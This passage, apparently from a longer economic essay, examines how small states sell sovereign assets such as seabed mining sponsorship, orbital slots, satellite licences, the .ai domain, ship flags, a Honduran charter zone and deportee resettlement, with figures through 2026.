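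This made sponsorship affordable for Nauru, but any developing member of the Authority can offer the same thing, and Kiribati, the Cook Islands and Jamaica have all done so. Nash's bargaining model implies that a seller with so many potential rivals should not expect much, and the known payments are small. Under an early agreement, Tonga was to receive $1.25 for each dry ton of nodules, up to three million tons a year. A ton contains about 1.4 kilograms of cobalt, which would have sold for $47 at the price of late November 2026, not counting the other metals or the cost of raising and refining the nodules. At three million tons, Tonga would receive $3.75 million a year, less than a thirtieth of what Kiribati earned from tuna in 2024.

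In June 2021 Nauru, a state of 12,000 people, used a 1994 agreement to give the International Seabed Authority two years to finish its mining rules. Any state whose company wants to mine can do this. If the Authority misses the deadline, its council must still consider an application and can approve it provisionally. The Authority's 170 members had to follow the procedure, but Nauru could not make them agree, and the deadline passed in July 2023 without any rules. The council then declared that no one should mine commercially until it had adopted rules, and it missed its own 2025 target for doing so. Around forty countries want a ban or a pause on mining.

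### The American route

On 24 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. Five days later The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for a permit under the US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. The area it asked to mine overlapped with the area Nauru sponsors. An American permit requires neither the Authority's approval nor a sponsoring state.

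Progress has been slower than the order implied. The agency in charge, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, rewrote its rules so that companies could apply for exploration and mining together. It later certified The Metals Company's exploration application, the first such certification since Trump took office. Conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026 because the agency had not published the supporting studies, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November, more than eighteen months after the order, the company still had no permission to mine. It expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

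A second company, Deep Sea Minerals, cleared an early stage of the same process in June (Schuler 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits* (Edstrom 2026) describes the government's plan to begin issuing permits within months as part of its search for critical minerals, including cobalt from outside Congo.

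### Who may permit mining on the high seas?

The United States never joined the Law of the Sea Convention and argues that the treaty therefore does not bind it. On this view, mining the deep seabed was one of the freedoms of the high seas, like fishing, before the convention existed, and it still is for non-members. The 1980 law claims no sovereignty over the seabed and only regulates what American companies do there. The United States also objected to the convention's mining rules in 1982. It signed the 1994 agreement that softened them, but the Senate has never approved either treaty.

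Opponents reply that the common-heritage principle has become customary law, which binds non-members too. The UN General Assembly declared the principle in 1970 by 108 votes to none, with the United States voting in favour, and nearly every state has since joined the convention. The usual answer is that a state doesn't have to follow a custom it objected to while the custom was forming, but lawyers disagree about whether the American objections were early and consistent enough. The opinion article *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026) presents the American policy as a way for companies to bypass UN protections.

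No court is likely to settle this soon, because the United States has not accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction. The convention may matter more through its effect on other countries, since it forbids members to recognise mining rights acquired outside the Authority's system. The Metals Company's parent is Canadian, its offshore partner is Swiss and it has planned to process nodules in Japan. All three countries are members. An American permit is therefore worth less than one the whole world accepts, unless the company can move its entire business to the United States.

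China called Trump's order a violation of international law. It has more exploration contracts with the Authority than any other country, so it benefits from the existing rules. If those rules collapsed, though, it could copy the American approach. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, condemned unilateral mining, and in July 2025 its council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaching their obligations. The Authority's strongest penalty would be to take away the company's contracts, which is a weaker threat now that the company no longer needs them.

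### What Nauru kept

Nauru renegotiated its sponsorship agreement with The Metals Company, and the two announced the new one on 4 June 2025. President David Adeang told parliament that it guaranteed Nauru's existing payments, training and community programmes, and that Nauru would continue to sponsor NORI and work with the Authority. According to his budget speech, *Appropriation Bill 2025-2026 Second Reading Speech* (Adeang, 2025), most of the money goes into a national trust fund. Tonga signed a revised agreement in August 2025.

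The company is trying to do without sponsorship but probably keeps paying for it as insurance. A court or a later president might cancel the American permit, and the contracts through Nauru and Tonga keep other companies from claiming the same ground under the Authority's rules. Friendly sponsors are also less likely to complain. But these payments are small compared with what the minerals might be worth, and the company would have less reason to make them once American permits had proved secure.

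Nauru was in a poor position to demand more. The IMF (2025) described it as highly vulnerable to external shocks, including cuts in aid. If it had ended the sponsorship, it would have lost its payments, and the company could have continued under American law. Continuing the sponsorship carries a legal risk. A sponsor must make sure its company obeys the convention, and it is unclear how Nauru could do that if the company's parent mined the same area under a permit the convention does not recognise.

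Its land has proved much easier to sell. On the day of the budget speech, Nauru and Australia signed a memorandum under which Nauru would take in people Australia wants to resettle in a third country. Australia is to put A$408 million into the trust fund and pay about A$70 million a year for running costs. Nauru's whole budget for 2025–26 was A$359 million. Australia cannot send people to another country without that country's consent, and few governments are willing to give it. (Nauru and several of its neighbours have also profited from their UN votes and their diplomatic recognition of Taiwan or China.)

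### The Cook Islands' own nodules

The Cook Islands, a self-governing country of about 15,000 people linked to New Zealand, has billions of tons of unusually cobalt-rich nodules inside its exclusive economic zone. The Authority has no jurisdiction over them. An American permit would not cover them either, since even under the US interpretation of the law they belong to the coastal state. A company that wants them has to deal with the Cook Islands government, which can set its own tax and royalty terms.

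In February 2025 the Cook Islands signed agreements with China that included cooperation on seabed minerals. New Zealand, which had not seen the agreements beforehand, suspended millions of dollars in aid, showing that a small state can lose aid by dealing with rival powers. In August the United States announced its own talks with the Cook Islands on seabed minerals.

The Cook Islands owns the nodules on its seabed but has not yet earned revenue from mining them. The government granted three companies exploration licences in 2022, and none of them has permission to mine. The nodules lie about 5,000 metres down, and nobody has shown that raising them is profitable. If robots made deep-sea mining cheap, the country's nodules would become more valuable, but so would those in international waters and in other countries' zones.

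In November 2026 the United States awarded its first seabed leases, in federal waters off neighbouring American Samoa (Euronews, *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling*, 2026). One company bid $6 million, or 19 cents an acre, for the right to explore 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026). The low price suggests either that buyers don't expect the minerals to make money for a long time or that few of them competed. American Samoa is a US territory, so the federal government made the decision rather than the islanders.

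A federal court has since halted the administration's Pacific seabed plans because regulators had not assessed the danger to endangered marine life, according to Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026). If the leases survive, American companies will have a deposit close to the Cook Islands' own and will not have to pay a foreign government for it.

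## Orbital slots, satellite licences and airspace

A state's bargaining power falls sharply where its sovereignty ends, as Nauru found on the seabed, and sovereignty also has an upper limit. Under the Chicago Convention, a state controls the airspace above its land and coastal waters, and scheduled airlines need its permission to enter. Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids any state to acquire part of outer space by claiming, using or occupying it. Governments have never agreed exactly where airspace ends, but many use a height of about 100 kilometres, and satellites fly higher than that.

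Satellites still need radio frequencies, and two satellites that use the same frequencies from nearly the same direction interfere with each other. Governments submit filings to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to prevent this. In most frequency bands, the first government to file has priority, but it loses that priority if no satellite is in place within seven years. A satellite company also needs a licence from each country where it has customers, because a customer's dish transmits from that country's territory.

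### The equatorial states' claim

The most valuable orbit in the 1970s was the geostationary one, 35,786 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above one spot and a fixed dish can point at it. Satellites on the same frequencies had to stay about two degrees apart, which left room for roughly 180 of them.

In December 1976 Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire met in Bogotá and claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. Brazil attended as an observer, although the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* lists its representative among the signatories. JAXA's text of the *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976) calls the orbit a natural resource. The seven states thus tried to extend permanent sovereignty over natural resources almost 36,000 kilometres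 upward. They argued that the Outer Space Treaty did not settle the matter because it never defines outer space. Under their claim, other countries' satellites could pass through but needed permission to be stationed there.

International law rules out the equatorial states' claim to geostationary orbit, as *The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit* concludes. The orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, and hardly anyone would say that outer space begins above that height. Developing countries away from the equator rejected the claim as strongly as rich countries did, according to van Fossen's *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga’s Satellite Venture* (1999), perhaps because they too would have had to ask the equatorial states for permission. None of the claimants could stop others from placing satellites there.

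According to Oberst's *Equitable Access To Space* (2002), ITU conferences debated the declaration in the 1980s but did not take it seriously. By 2002 Colombia was asking for fair access to the orbit, but it never quite dropped the older claim. When it raised the matter again at a 2015 ITU conference, seventeen states, including the United States and Britain, refused to recognise the claim.

### Tonga's slots

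Tonga, which had fewer than 100,000 people, used the ITU's rules instead of challenging them. Mats Nilson, an American who had been chief planner at the international satellite organisation Intelsat, noticed that any government could reserve unused orbital positions for free, without showing that it could pay for a satellite. In March 1990 Tonga filed for sixteen, almost 9 percent of the world's total. Nilson hoped to rent each one out for $2 million a year.

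Five of Intelsat's member countries protested that Tonga was hoarding orbital positions to rent them out. In June 1991 Tonga agreed to keep six and give up the rest, but it soon added another three. Only five countries held more.

Tonga struggled to rent out its orbital positions. Indonesia moved a satellite into one of them in 1992, and Tonga later accused it of jamming signals there. Tonga's first tenant, the American company Rimsat, went bankrupt, and its Russian suppliers took back the satellites. By early 1998 only two of the nine positions were earning fees. Van Fossen found that the national trust fund received about $640,000 in 1994 and $490,000 in 1995, less than 5 percent of what Nilson had projected.

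A dispute with China brought in far more. In 2006 Tonga discovered that a Chinese state agency had put a satellite at 130° East, where Tonga had priority. Tonga could not remove it, but China wanted undisputed rights to the position and planned to launch a new satellite there. Tonga's negotiators asked for $75 million and settled for $49.9 million, which China insisted on calling aid. According to the Supreme Court of Tonga's judgment in *Public Service Association Incorporation v Kingdom of Tonga* (2018), the negotiators had stressed how badly the country needed money after riots in its capital. By Muthoo's reasoning, revealing that need would have weakened their bargaining position.

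Most of the money went to Tongasat, a private company that managed the slots for the government. Princess Salote Pilolevu Tuita owned 80 percent of it. Tongasat received about $31 million in cash, and another $15.5 million paid off debts and taxes it owed the state. Only $3.5 million was new money for the state, so the state captured 7 percent of the rent, or 38 percent if one counts the debts and taxes. The last agreed revenue-sharing terms would have given it 60 percent.

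Tongasat had paid for all the negotiations, and a former prime minister testified that its contract was unfair to the company. The court still ruled the payments to Tongasat unlawful, because parliament had never authorised them. It did not order Tongasat to repay the money, since only the government could sue for that and had not done so. A year later the government was pursuing the company and accused a royal princess of stripping its assets, according to RNZ's *Tonga's Supreme Court stays Tongasat appeal until costs paid* (2019).

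### What a reserved slot is worth

Developing countries won a guaranteed share of the geostationary orbit in 1988, when ITU members adopted a plan that reserves one position for every member state, whether or not it ever launches a satellite. Each state gets 800 megahertz of spectrum in each direction for a service covering its own territory, and nobody can take this allotment by filing first.

The reservation is worth little to most poor states. A geostationary satellite typically costs $100 million to $300 million including launch, and a small country cannot fill one with its own traffic. A single beam using 800 megahertz carries perhaps 2 gigabits a second. SpaceX, the American rocket and satellite company, says that one of its recent Starlink satellites carries almost 100 gigabits a second, though each spends most of its time over other countries. Starlink's satellites fly only a few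 hundred kilometres up, so their signals also arrive much faster. American regulators have allowed the company 15,000 of them, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC approves major expansion for SpaceX*.

Instead of a reserved slot, buyers can now often use a low-orbit network that already passes overhead, so the slot can earn little rent. China paid Tonga well for a particular position over Asia that China was already using, and few national slots would attract a buyer like that.

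No country has a reserved share of low orbits, so a poor state's main asset there is its right to file for satellites with the ITU. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 327,000 satellites on behalf of a private company, E-Space. But any other ITU member could have done the same, so Rwanda was in much the same position as a state that sponsors seabed mining. Poor states could try to change the rules at ITU conferences, where they often vote in regional blocs.

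### Licensing Starlink

States have more to withhold when a satellite company wants to sell to their people. The best-documented cases involve Starlink. Its owner, SpaceX, bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, so governments that license Starlink are now dealing with a company that owns an AI developer.

On 2 April 2025 President Trump imposed a 50 percent tariff on imports from Lesotho, the highest for any country, which threatened up to 12,000 factory jobs. He soon suspended most of it for 90 days. *Lesotho under pressure to approve Starlink licence* (Mokhethi, 2025) reports that on 9 April Lesotho's prime minister said his government was removing barriers to American companies, including Starlink. GroundUp's *Lesotho gives in, approves Starlink licence* reports that the regulator approved a ten-year licence for Starlink days later.

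Lesotho's regulator approved Starlink's licence a year after the company applied, and called the approval a milestone in the country's digital transformation. A local campaign group, Section Two, called it a betrayal, partly because Starlink's local company is entirely foreign-owned. The foreign minister told reporters that the licence and the tariff talks "should not be conflated" (Jacaranda FM, *Lesotho grants license to Musk's Starlink*). But Lesotho officials had told the American embassy they hoped the licence would help reduce the US tariff, according to a Mother Jones report cited by ProPublica. Washington later set Lesotho's tariff at 15 percent, the same rate as for dozens of other countries, so it is hard to tell whether the licence helped reduce it.

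ProPublica's fullest account is about Gambia, where about half the people live on less than $4 a day. In February 2025 the American ambassador met the communications minister, Lamin Jabbi, who had been slow to approve Starlink. She listed American aid projects under review, including a $25 million project to improve the electricity system. Jabbi's deputy took this as a veiled threat. In March the ambassador asked Gambia's president to "facilitate the necessary approvals". Jabbi had still not given way when ProPublica published its account that spring.

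The State Department replied that any patriotic American should want an American company to succeed abroad, especially against Chinese competitors. The White House said Musk, then a presidential adviser, had nothing to do with deals involving Starlink. American diplomats also lobbied for Starlink in Bangladesh, which approved it. That effort began under President Biden, so commercial lobbying was not new. But ten current and former State Department officials told ProPublica that the tactics were an alarming departure from normal practice.

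Other governments have refused to license Starlink. Namibia rejected its application in March 2026 and confirmed the decision in June, according to Xinhua's *Namibia regulator upholds rejection of Starlink licence bid* (2026). The regulator cited national security, the company's compliance record, and its lack of an exemption from a rule requiring 51 percent Namibian ownership.

South Africa requires 30 percent ownership by historically disadvantaged groups. Starlink had not applied for a licence there by June 2026, as Mzekandaba (2026) noted in *No Starlink licence application in SA yet*. Musk calls the ownership rules racist. President Cyril Ramaphosa replied that every country sets terms for foreign companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘Loyal to your old country’*. The communications minister wanted to let companies invest in local programmes instead of selling shares, but the regulator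 said in May 2026 that this would require changing the law.

### What refusal costs each side

Starlink's satellites pass over Namibia whether or not the company has customers there, so serving the country would cost little and most of the income would be profit. That should give the government a good bargaining position, since the company earns nothing in Namibia without an agreement.

The sums are small, however. If 20,000 Gambians paid $30 a month, Starlink would take in $7.2 million a year, less than a tenth of a percent of SpaceX's revenue. Gambia's utilities regulator wanted a licence fee of $85,000, about 1 percent of that revenue in Gambia. Starlink thought the fee too expensive, and the ambassador spoke to local officials, who then pressed the regulator to drop it.

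Refusing a licence leaves a poor country's rural areas with slow internet or none. More than 5,000 Namibians signed a petition asking their regulator to reconsider its refusal. But Starlink could take customers from telecom companies, which provide at least 20 percent of Gambia's tax revenue. The larger risk of refusing is that a government might lose aid or export markets. Namibia and South Africa may have been able to hold out partly because they are richer than Lesotho and Gambia.

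A state that refuses a satellite licence depends largely on the company to enforce the refusal, because the company knows where its dishes are and can switch them off. Musk wrote in 2021 that foreign regulators "can shake their fist at the sky." Iran complained to the ITU that Starlink was operating there without permission, and the ITU's radio board agreed but could not make the company stop. Service sent straight to ordinary phones will be even harder to block, because customs officers will have no dishes to seize.

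A landing right is also worth only what a country's people can spend, so under full automation it would lose value as their labor did.

### Charging for airspace

States can close their airspace much more effectively, since airliners are easy to track and no airline will risk losing a plane. But the Chicago Convention forbids fees solely for the right to fly over a country. Charges are supposed to pay for services such as air traffic control, which limits the rent a state can collect.

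Pakistan earned an average of $760,000 a day from overflights in 2025, or about $280 million a year, according to figures its defence ministry gave parliament. In April 2025, during a crisis over Kashmir, Pakistan and India closed their airspace to each other's aircraft. The ministry put Pakistan's lost revenue at 4.1 billion rupees, about $14 million, in a little over two months. Air India estimated that longer routes would cost it $600 million a year. At those rates, Pakistan's closure cost Air India more than seven times what it cost Pakistan.

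Air India would presumably have paid well above the usual fees to keep flying the shorter routes. Pakistan could use that willingness to pay for political pressure but could not lawfully charge more because of it. Afghanistan, which is much poorer, has charged about $700 a flight, while an hour's detour in a large jet can cost ten times as much. Airlines can often choose among several countries on the way from Europe to Asia, which also keeps fees down. Overflight income should survive automation better than income from satellite licences, because the airlines' customers are mostly foreigners travelling between richer places.

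### Data centres in orbit

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved SpaceX's request to put up to one million data-centre satellites in orbit, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites* (2026). The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026). SpaceX must launch the first by November 2033, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

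Solar panels would power the chips, and radiators would shed the chips' heat into space. Whether this makes sense depends mainly on launch prices. Google researchers on a similar project, Suncatcher, estimated in 2025 that launch prices would have to fall from about $3,600 a kilogram to about $200. A current Starlink satellite weighs roughly 20 kilograms for every kilowatt it generates. The table spreads the launch cost over five years and compares it with what Araico is to pay for electricity in Paraguay.

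| Source of power | Cost per kilowatt per year |
|---|---|
| Electricity at Yguazú, Paraguay, at $48 per MWh | $420 |
| Launch at $3,600 a kilogram | about $15,000 |
| Launch at $200 a kilogram | about $800 |
| Launch at $200, satellites half as heavy | about $400 |

At $3,600 a kilogram, launching enough satellites to match the 280 MW centre at Yguazú would cost about $4 billion a year, far more than the estimated $2.5 billion for the whole centre on the ground. At $200 a kilogram, using orbit instead of Paraguay's electricity would add about 4 percent to total costs. The last row uses the weight SpaceX assumed in its application. These figures leave out the cost of building the satellites. Failed chips would also be hard to replace in orbit. Amazon, which has its own satellite network, told the FCC that the plan was speculative. Starship, the rocket SpaceX is counting on to cut launch costs,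 was still making test flights in November 2026.

If the costs do fall, SpaceX would need very little from poor states. The satellites would fly over their territory, but above their airspace. According to SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), the satellites would communicate almost entirely by laser, with radio only as a backup. The ITU does not allocate laser frequencies, and the United States can file for the radio frequencies itself.

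Even a launch site on the equator, such as Kenya or Brazil could offer, would be of little use. The Earth's spin gives a rocket launched eastward from the equator extra speed for orbits that stay near the equator, but SpaceX plans to put half the satellites in orbits that reach about 30 degrees north and south, just beyond the latitude of its sites in Texas and Florida. The other half would pass near the poles, and the Earth's spin doesn't help rockets reach those orbits.

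SpaceX would still need a country's permission to sell computing to customers there through Starlink dishes, but not to train AI models in orbit or sell the results elsewhere.

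## Selling legal jurisdiction through internet domains, ship flags and a charter city

A company that moves its machines into orbit still needs a government to register it and license its satellites. Governments also give ships their nationality and decide whose law applies on a piece of land and which foreigners may live there. Only governments can grant these legal statuses, although both dependent territories and independent states can grant internet addresses.

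Granting the legal status costs a government very little, so almost the whole price is economic rent. Even a landlocked country with ordinary farmland can sell it, since it requires no minerals, rivers or fisheries, but the country faces potential competition from nearly two hundred other governments.

### Anguilla's two letters

Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean with about 16,000 people, controls the internet addresses that end in .ai. Two-letter endings come from the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) list of country codes. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, delegates each ending to a manager for that country or territory. Anguilla received .ai in 1995, according to *Anguilla Strikes Digital Gold* (Robinson, 2025). Euronews (2024) reported that Ellis Webster, the premier at the time, called it luck that the letters went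 to Anguilla rather than nearby Antigua. The letters had once been the code of a French territory in East Africa, which became independent as Djibouti in 1977 and took different letters.

| Period | .ai revenue, EC$ million | US$ million | Share of government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 86.8 | 32 | about 20% |
| 2024 | 104.3 | 39 | 22% |
| 2025 | 230.5 | 85 | about 40% |
| First half of 2026 | 196.8 | 73 | probably over half |

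The revenue figures come from two Anguilla Focus articles, *ai domain surge brings EC$230m windfall to Anguilla in 2025* and *ai revenue on course to surpass 2025* (2026). The 2023 share comes from ABC News' *How the tiny Caribbean island of Anguilla has turned the AI boom*, which put the share at around 5 percent before the boom. The later shares use total revenue from the Government of Anguilla's *2026 Estimates of Recurrent Revenue, Expenditure & Capital* (2025), and the last one assumes that other revenue arrived evenly and as budgeted. In 2025, .ai domains brought in more than $5,000 per resident.

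In 2024, Anguilla's registry charged $140 to register a .ai address for two years, the shortest term it sells. *ai hits seven figures, raises prices* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the registry raised the price by 14.3 percent in early 2026, or about $10 a year. That brought the price to about $80 a year, roughly eight times the wholesale price of a .com address. Anguilla also auctions expired names, one of which sold for $405,000 in 2025, according to Anguilla Focus' *ai on track to exceed one million registered domains by early 2026*.

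An American company, Identity Digital, has run the registry since January 2025 under a five-year agreement. Webster said the company would keep a small percentage of the fees, but neither side has published the figure. Monthly revenue more than doubled in the first four months after the company took over, though demand was already rising. Robinson contrasts the arrangement with those of small countries that sold their domain endings outright to foreign companies. Anguilla seems to capture most of the rent from its domain, unlike Congo with cobalt or Tonga with its orbital slots.

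Income from .ai domains has already led Anguilla to replace its general sales tax with lighter taxes, in August 2025. The government expected total tax revenue to be about 10 percent lower in 2026 than in 2024. Without .ai, its budgeted revenue for 2026 would not cover day-to-day spending, let alone the new roads and the airport. Chile similarly abolished its sales tax in 1884 and relied on nitrate revenue.

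Anguilla is better prepared for a fall in revenue than Chile was. According to the Government of Anguilla's *2026 Budget Address*, public debt was on course to be below 20 percent of national income by the end of 2025, and the government held enough cash to cover about 315 days of spending.

### Fashion, Slovenia and .io

The number of registered .ai names rose from 107,000 in 2020 to 359,000 in 2023, by the count in Hogan Lovells' *AI reaches the 1 million mark*, and passed a million in January 2026. Much of the recent revenue comes from that growth, because a new customer pays for two years at once. If new registrations stopped, the existing million names would bring in about $72 million a year at first, assuming that owners renewed 90 percent of names each time they came due, which is the approximate renewal rate Hogan Lovells gives. Revenue would then be about half its level in the first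 half of 2026 and would shrink by about 5 percent a year. That renewal rate comes from a boom, however, and people who bought names to resell may drop them sooner than businesses that use them.

Monthly revenue peaked at EC$39.3 million in March 2026 and had dropped by about a quarter by June. In September President Trump told the United Nations that the US government would call AI "Super Intelligence", and he ordered federal agencies to use the new name and its initials, which match Slovenia's domain ending, .si. Slovenia's registry recorded fewer than 2,000 new names in August but 20,276 in a single day in early October, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump’s AI rename sends Slovenia’s .si domains to 20,000 in a day*.

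So far the rush for .si names looks more like a second craze than the end of the .ai one. At one large registrar, Dynadot, new .si names outnumbered new .ai names by about ten to one in the third quarter, but .ai registrations in September were only slightly below their level at the start of the year, according to CircleID's *si Registrations Overtake .ai as AI-Related Domain Demand Shifts*. More than half of the .si names bought early through Dynadot went up for resale. The resale market for .ai names has been erratic. CircleID's *com Domain Sales Reach Record $93.3 Million as .ai Volume Falls 82%* reports that .ai sales through one payment service fell from $37.7 million to $6.9 million in a quarter, while the typical price of a name made of an English word nearly doubled. That money goes to private sellers, so resales matter to Anguilla mainly as a sign of demand.

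A company that has built its business on a .ai address would find it expensive to move, so Anguilla could probably raise renewal fees a good deal before most such companies left. This is another obsolescing bargain, in which the company's sunk investment is a brand name rather than a mine. But new customers would notice the higher fees and might choose a different domain. Anguilla also could not use its control of .ai to win larger concessions from an AI company. If it cancelled x.ai, the address of Elon Musk's xAI, the company would switch to another one, and every other customer would have a reason to do the same.

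The revenue also depends on decisions made outside the island. Britain can legislate for Anguilla and appoints its governor, who has to sign the budget into law, but it has not claimed a share of the money. British rule may reassure customers, since the final court of appeal sits in London. ICANN could not simply give .ai to someone else, but it follows the ISO list of country codes, which includes Anguilla because it is a separate territory. If Anguilla had stayed in its union with Saint Kitts and Nevis, which it formally left in 1980, it might not have had its own domain.

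The .io domain shows how this can go wrong. It belongs to the British Indian Ocean Territory, and technology companies like it because programmers use "I/O" for input and output. Britain agreed in 2025 to hand the islands to Mauritius. If that happens and ISO removes the territory's country code, ICANN's policy is to shut the domain down after five years, or up to ten with an extension. ICANN has retired domains before, including Yugoslavia's, though the Soviet Union's .su remained in use for decades after the country dissolved. The long notice would protect companies from a sudden loss, but also give them time to stop paying. The British government has said it receives nothing from .io. Identity Digital owns the company that manages the domain, and the islanders whom Britain removed from the territory have had no share of the revenue.

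### Ship flags

A ship on the high seas is subject almost entirely to the law of the state whose flag it flies. The Law of the Sea Convention lets every state, even a landlocked one, set its own conditions for granting its flag. It requires a "genuine link" between ship and state but does not define the term. Open registries use this freedom to accept ships whose owners live elsewhere. American shipowners began moving to Panama's flag in the 1920s, partly to escape Prohibition and American wages, and Liberia opened its registry in 1948 with the help of a former US secretary of state.

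At the start of 2024, ships registered in Liberia made up about 17 percent of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity, those in Panama 16 percent and those in the Marshall Islands 13 percent, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade agency. These three small countries therefore had legal authority over almost half of the world's merchant shipping, although hardly any of the ships' owners lived in them.

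Panama and Liberia earn little from registering ships. Panama's yearly tax is 10 cents per net ton, a measure of cargo space, so a ship of 50,000 net tons pays $5,000, plus a few thousand dollars in fixed charges. Crewing and maintaining the ship costs about that much every day or two. Liberia's treasury has received roughly $10 million to $20 million a year, which is at most about 5 cents for each ton its fleet can carry.

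The export-tax formula shows why even a large market share gives the three countries little power to raise prices. Rival registries can expand simply by issuing more certificates. If a 1 percent price increase led them to expand by 20 percent, and the three countries acted as a single seller with 46 percent of the market, the residual demand elasticity would be about 23, even if shipowners could not do without a flag. The best tax would then be about 4 percent of the price. Congo had 73 percent of mined cobalt, but it could multiply the price mainly because nobody could open a rival mine quickly. A shipowner can change flags in days, and more than thirty countries would gladly register the ship.

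Port states also limit what a flag is worth. Their inspectors may board any foreign ship in harbour and detain it until the owner fixes what is wrong. A group of European countries and Canada publishes a blacklist of flags whose ships it detains too often, and inspects those ships more often. A day's delay can cost more than the flag costs in a year, so good owners pay for a flag that inspectors trust, and a registry has to spend money on supervision to keep them. Gabon, by contrast, found customers among the owners of old tankers carrying Russian oil under Western sanctions. In 2025 the US Federal Maritime Commission opened an inquiry into lax registries, whose ships it can bar from American ports.

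Private companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshall Islands ship registries and keep part of the fees. Liberia's registry kept collecting fees through the country's civil wars, and UN investigators reported in 2001 that some of the proceeds had paid for arms shipments to President Charles Taylor's government. The Argument predicts that the rent from automated mines will likewise go to whoever controls the government.

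One of the main attractions of an open registry is that shipowners can hire cheap crews from anywhere, and full automation would remove it. A crewless ship would still need a flag, but its owner would have less reason to avoid a rich country's flag.

### Próspera

Honduras went much further and let a company write most of the law for a piece of its territory. In January 2013 its Congress amended the constitution to allow zones with their own rules, courts and taxes, known as ZEDEs from their Spanish initials, and in September it passed the law that set them up. The Supreme Court's constitutional panel had struck down an earlier version in 2012 by four votes to one, and Congress had then dismissed the four judges in the majority.

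Honduras Próspera, a company registered in Delaware, opened its zone on the island of Roatán in 2020 with money from well-known American technology investors. Honduran criminal law still applies there. For most other purposes, a business can choose the regulations of one of several dozen countries or propose its own, and private arbitrators settle disputes. Taxes are low, and the national government receives 12 percent of what the zone collects. Promoters of such zones hope permissive laws will also attract AI companies.

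The zones were unpopular, and Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after promising to abolish them. In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law. It also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but never held the second vote that an amendment needs. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, by eight votes to seven, that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start.

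Próspera kept operating throughout. In December 2022 it had filed a claim for about $10.7 billion, a third of Honduras's yearly national income, at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. Honduras withdrew from ICSID in 2024, but this didn't stop the existing case. In February 2025 the tribunal rejected Honduras's objection that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. The claim was still pending when Nasry Asfura became president in January 2026. His party had created the zones and President Trump had endorsed him, so a settlement was probably more likely than it had been under Castro.

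Próspera argues that it did what Honduras had invited it to do. The law promised investors stability, the company says it had a fifty-year guarantee, and people built homes and businesses relying on those commitments. Its supporters add that nobody has to live in the charter city, and that a poor country with weak courts has few other ways to persuade investors that its rules will last.

Honduras and the zone's critics reply that the country never validly made the promise. Congress had removed the judges who stood in the way, and Juan Orlando Hernández, who led Congress in 2013 and then became president, was later convicted in New York of drug trafficking. Trump pardoned him in 2025. Villagers next to the zone say nobody properly consulted them, and they fear losing their land. The constitutional objection is that one legislature cannot sign away a later one's power to make law. The claim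 also offends people because it is around a hundred times what the company said it had invested.

Both sides have a point, but the outcome may not depend on which has the better one. Ordinarily, a Honduran government can repeal a Honduran law, and an investor who objects has to persuade a Honduran court. But the free-trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic lets American investors take the state to an international tribunal and demand compensation if it expropriates their property or treats them unfairly. The tribunal cannot restore the law, but it can award money. Courts in more than 150 countries must enforce an ICSID award much as they would a final judgment of their own, so the winner can pursue the state's commercial assets abroad. Changing the constitution is no defence, because a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty.

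Under the treaty, Honduras can thus take back its jurisdiction but may have to pay compensation. If the government thought it had a one in ten chance of losing the full amount, the expected cost of repeal would be more than $1 billion. A tribunal might well award only the money invested, as tribunals often do with young projects, but even $100 million would be far more than the state had earned from the zone. In Nash's model, the claim worsens Honduras's fallback and strengthens the company's position in any settlement talks.

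A poor state might sensibly bind itself like this, since investors who fear the obsolescing bargain should pay more for a promise that is expensive to break. Honduras took on the risk in return for only 12 percent of some very low taxes.

### Taking other countries' deportees

Nauru is paid to take in people another government wants to deport, and since 2025 the United States has made similar deals with a number of other small or poor states. The table leaves out running costs and uses the largest number of people each agreement covers.

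| Receiving state | Paid by | Payment | People covered | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | United States | $6 million for one year | 300 | $20,000 |
| Rwanda | United States | $7.5 million | 250 | $30,000 |
| Eswatini | United States | $5.1 million | 160 | $32,000 |
| Palau | United States | $7.5 million | 75 | $100,000 |
| Nauru | Australia | A$408 million | about 350 | about $750,000 |

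Human Rights Watch made the terms for Rwanda and Eswatini public. Equatorial Guinea also received $7.5 million. The United States has paid more per person than the table implies, because it sent few people at first. By late 2025 Rwanda had taken seven and Eswatini fifteen.

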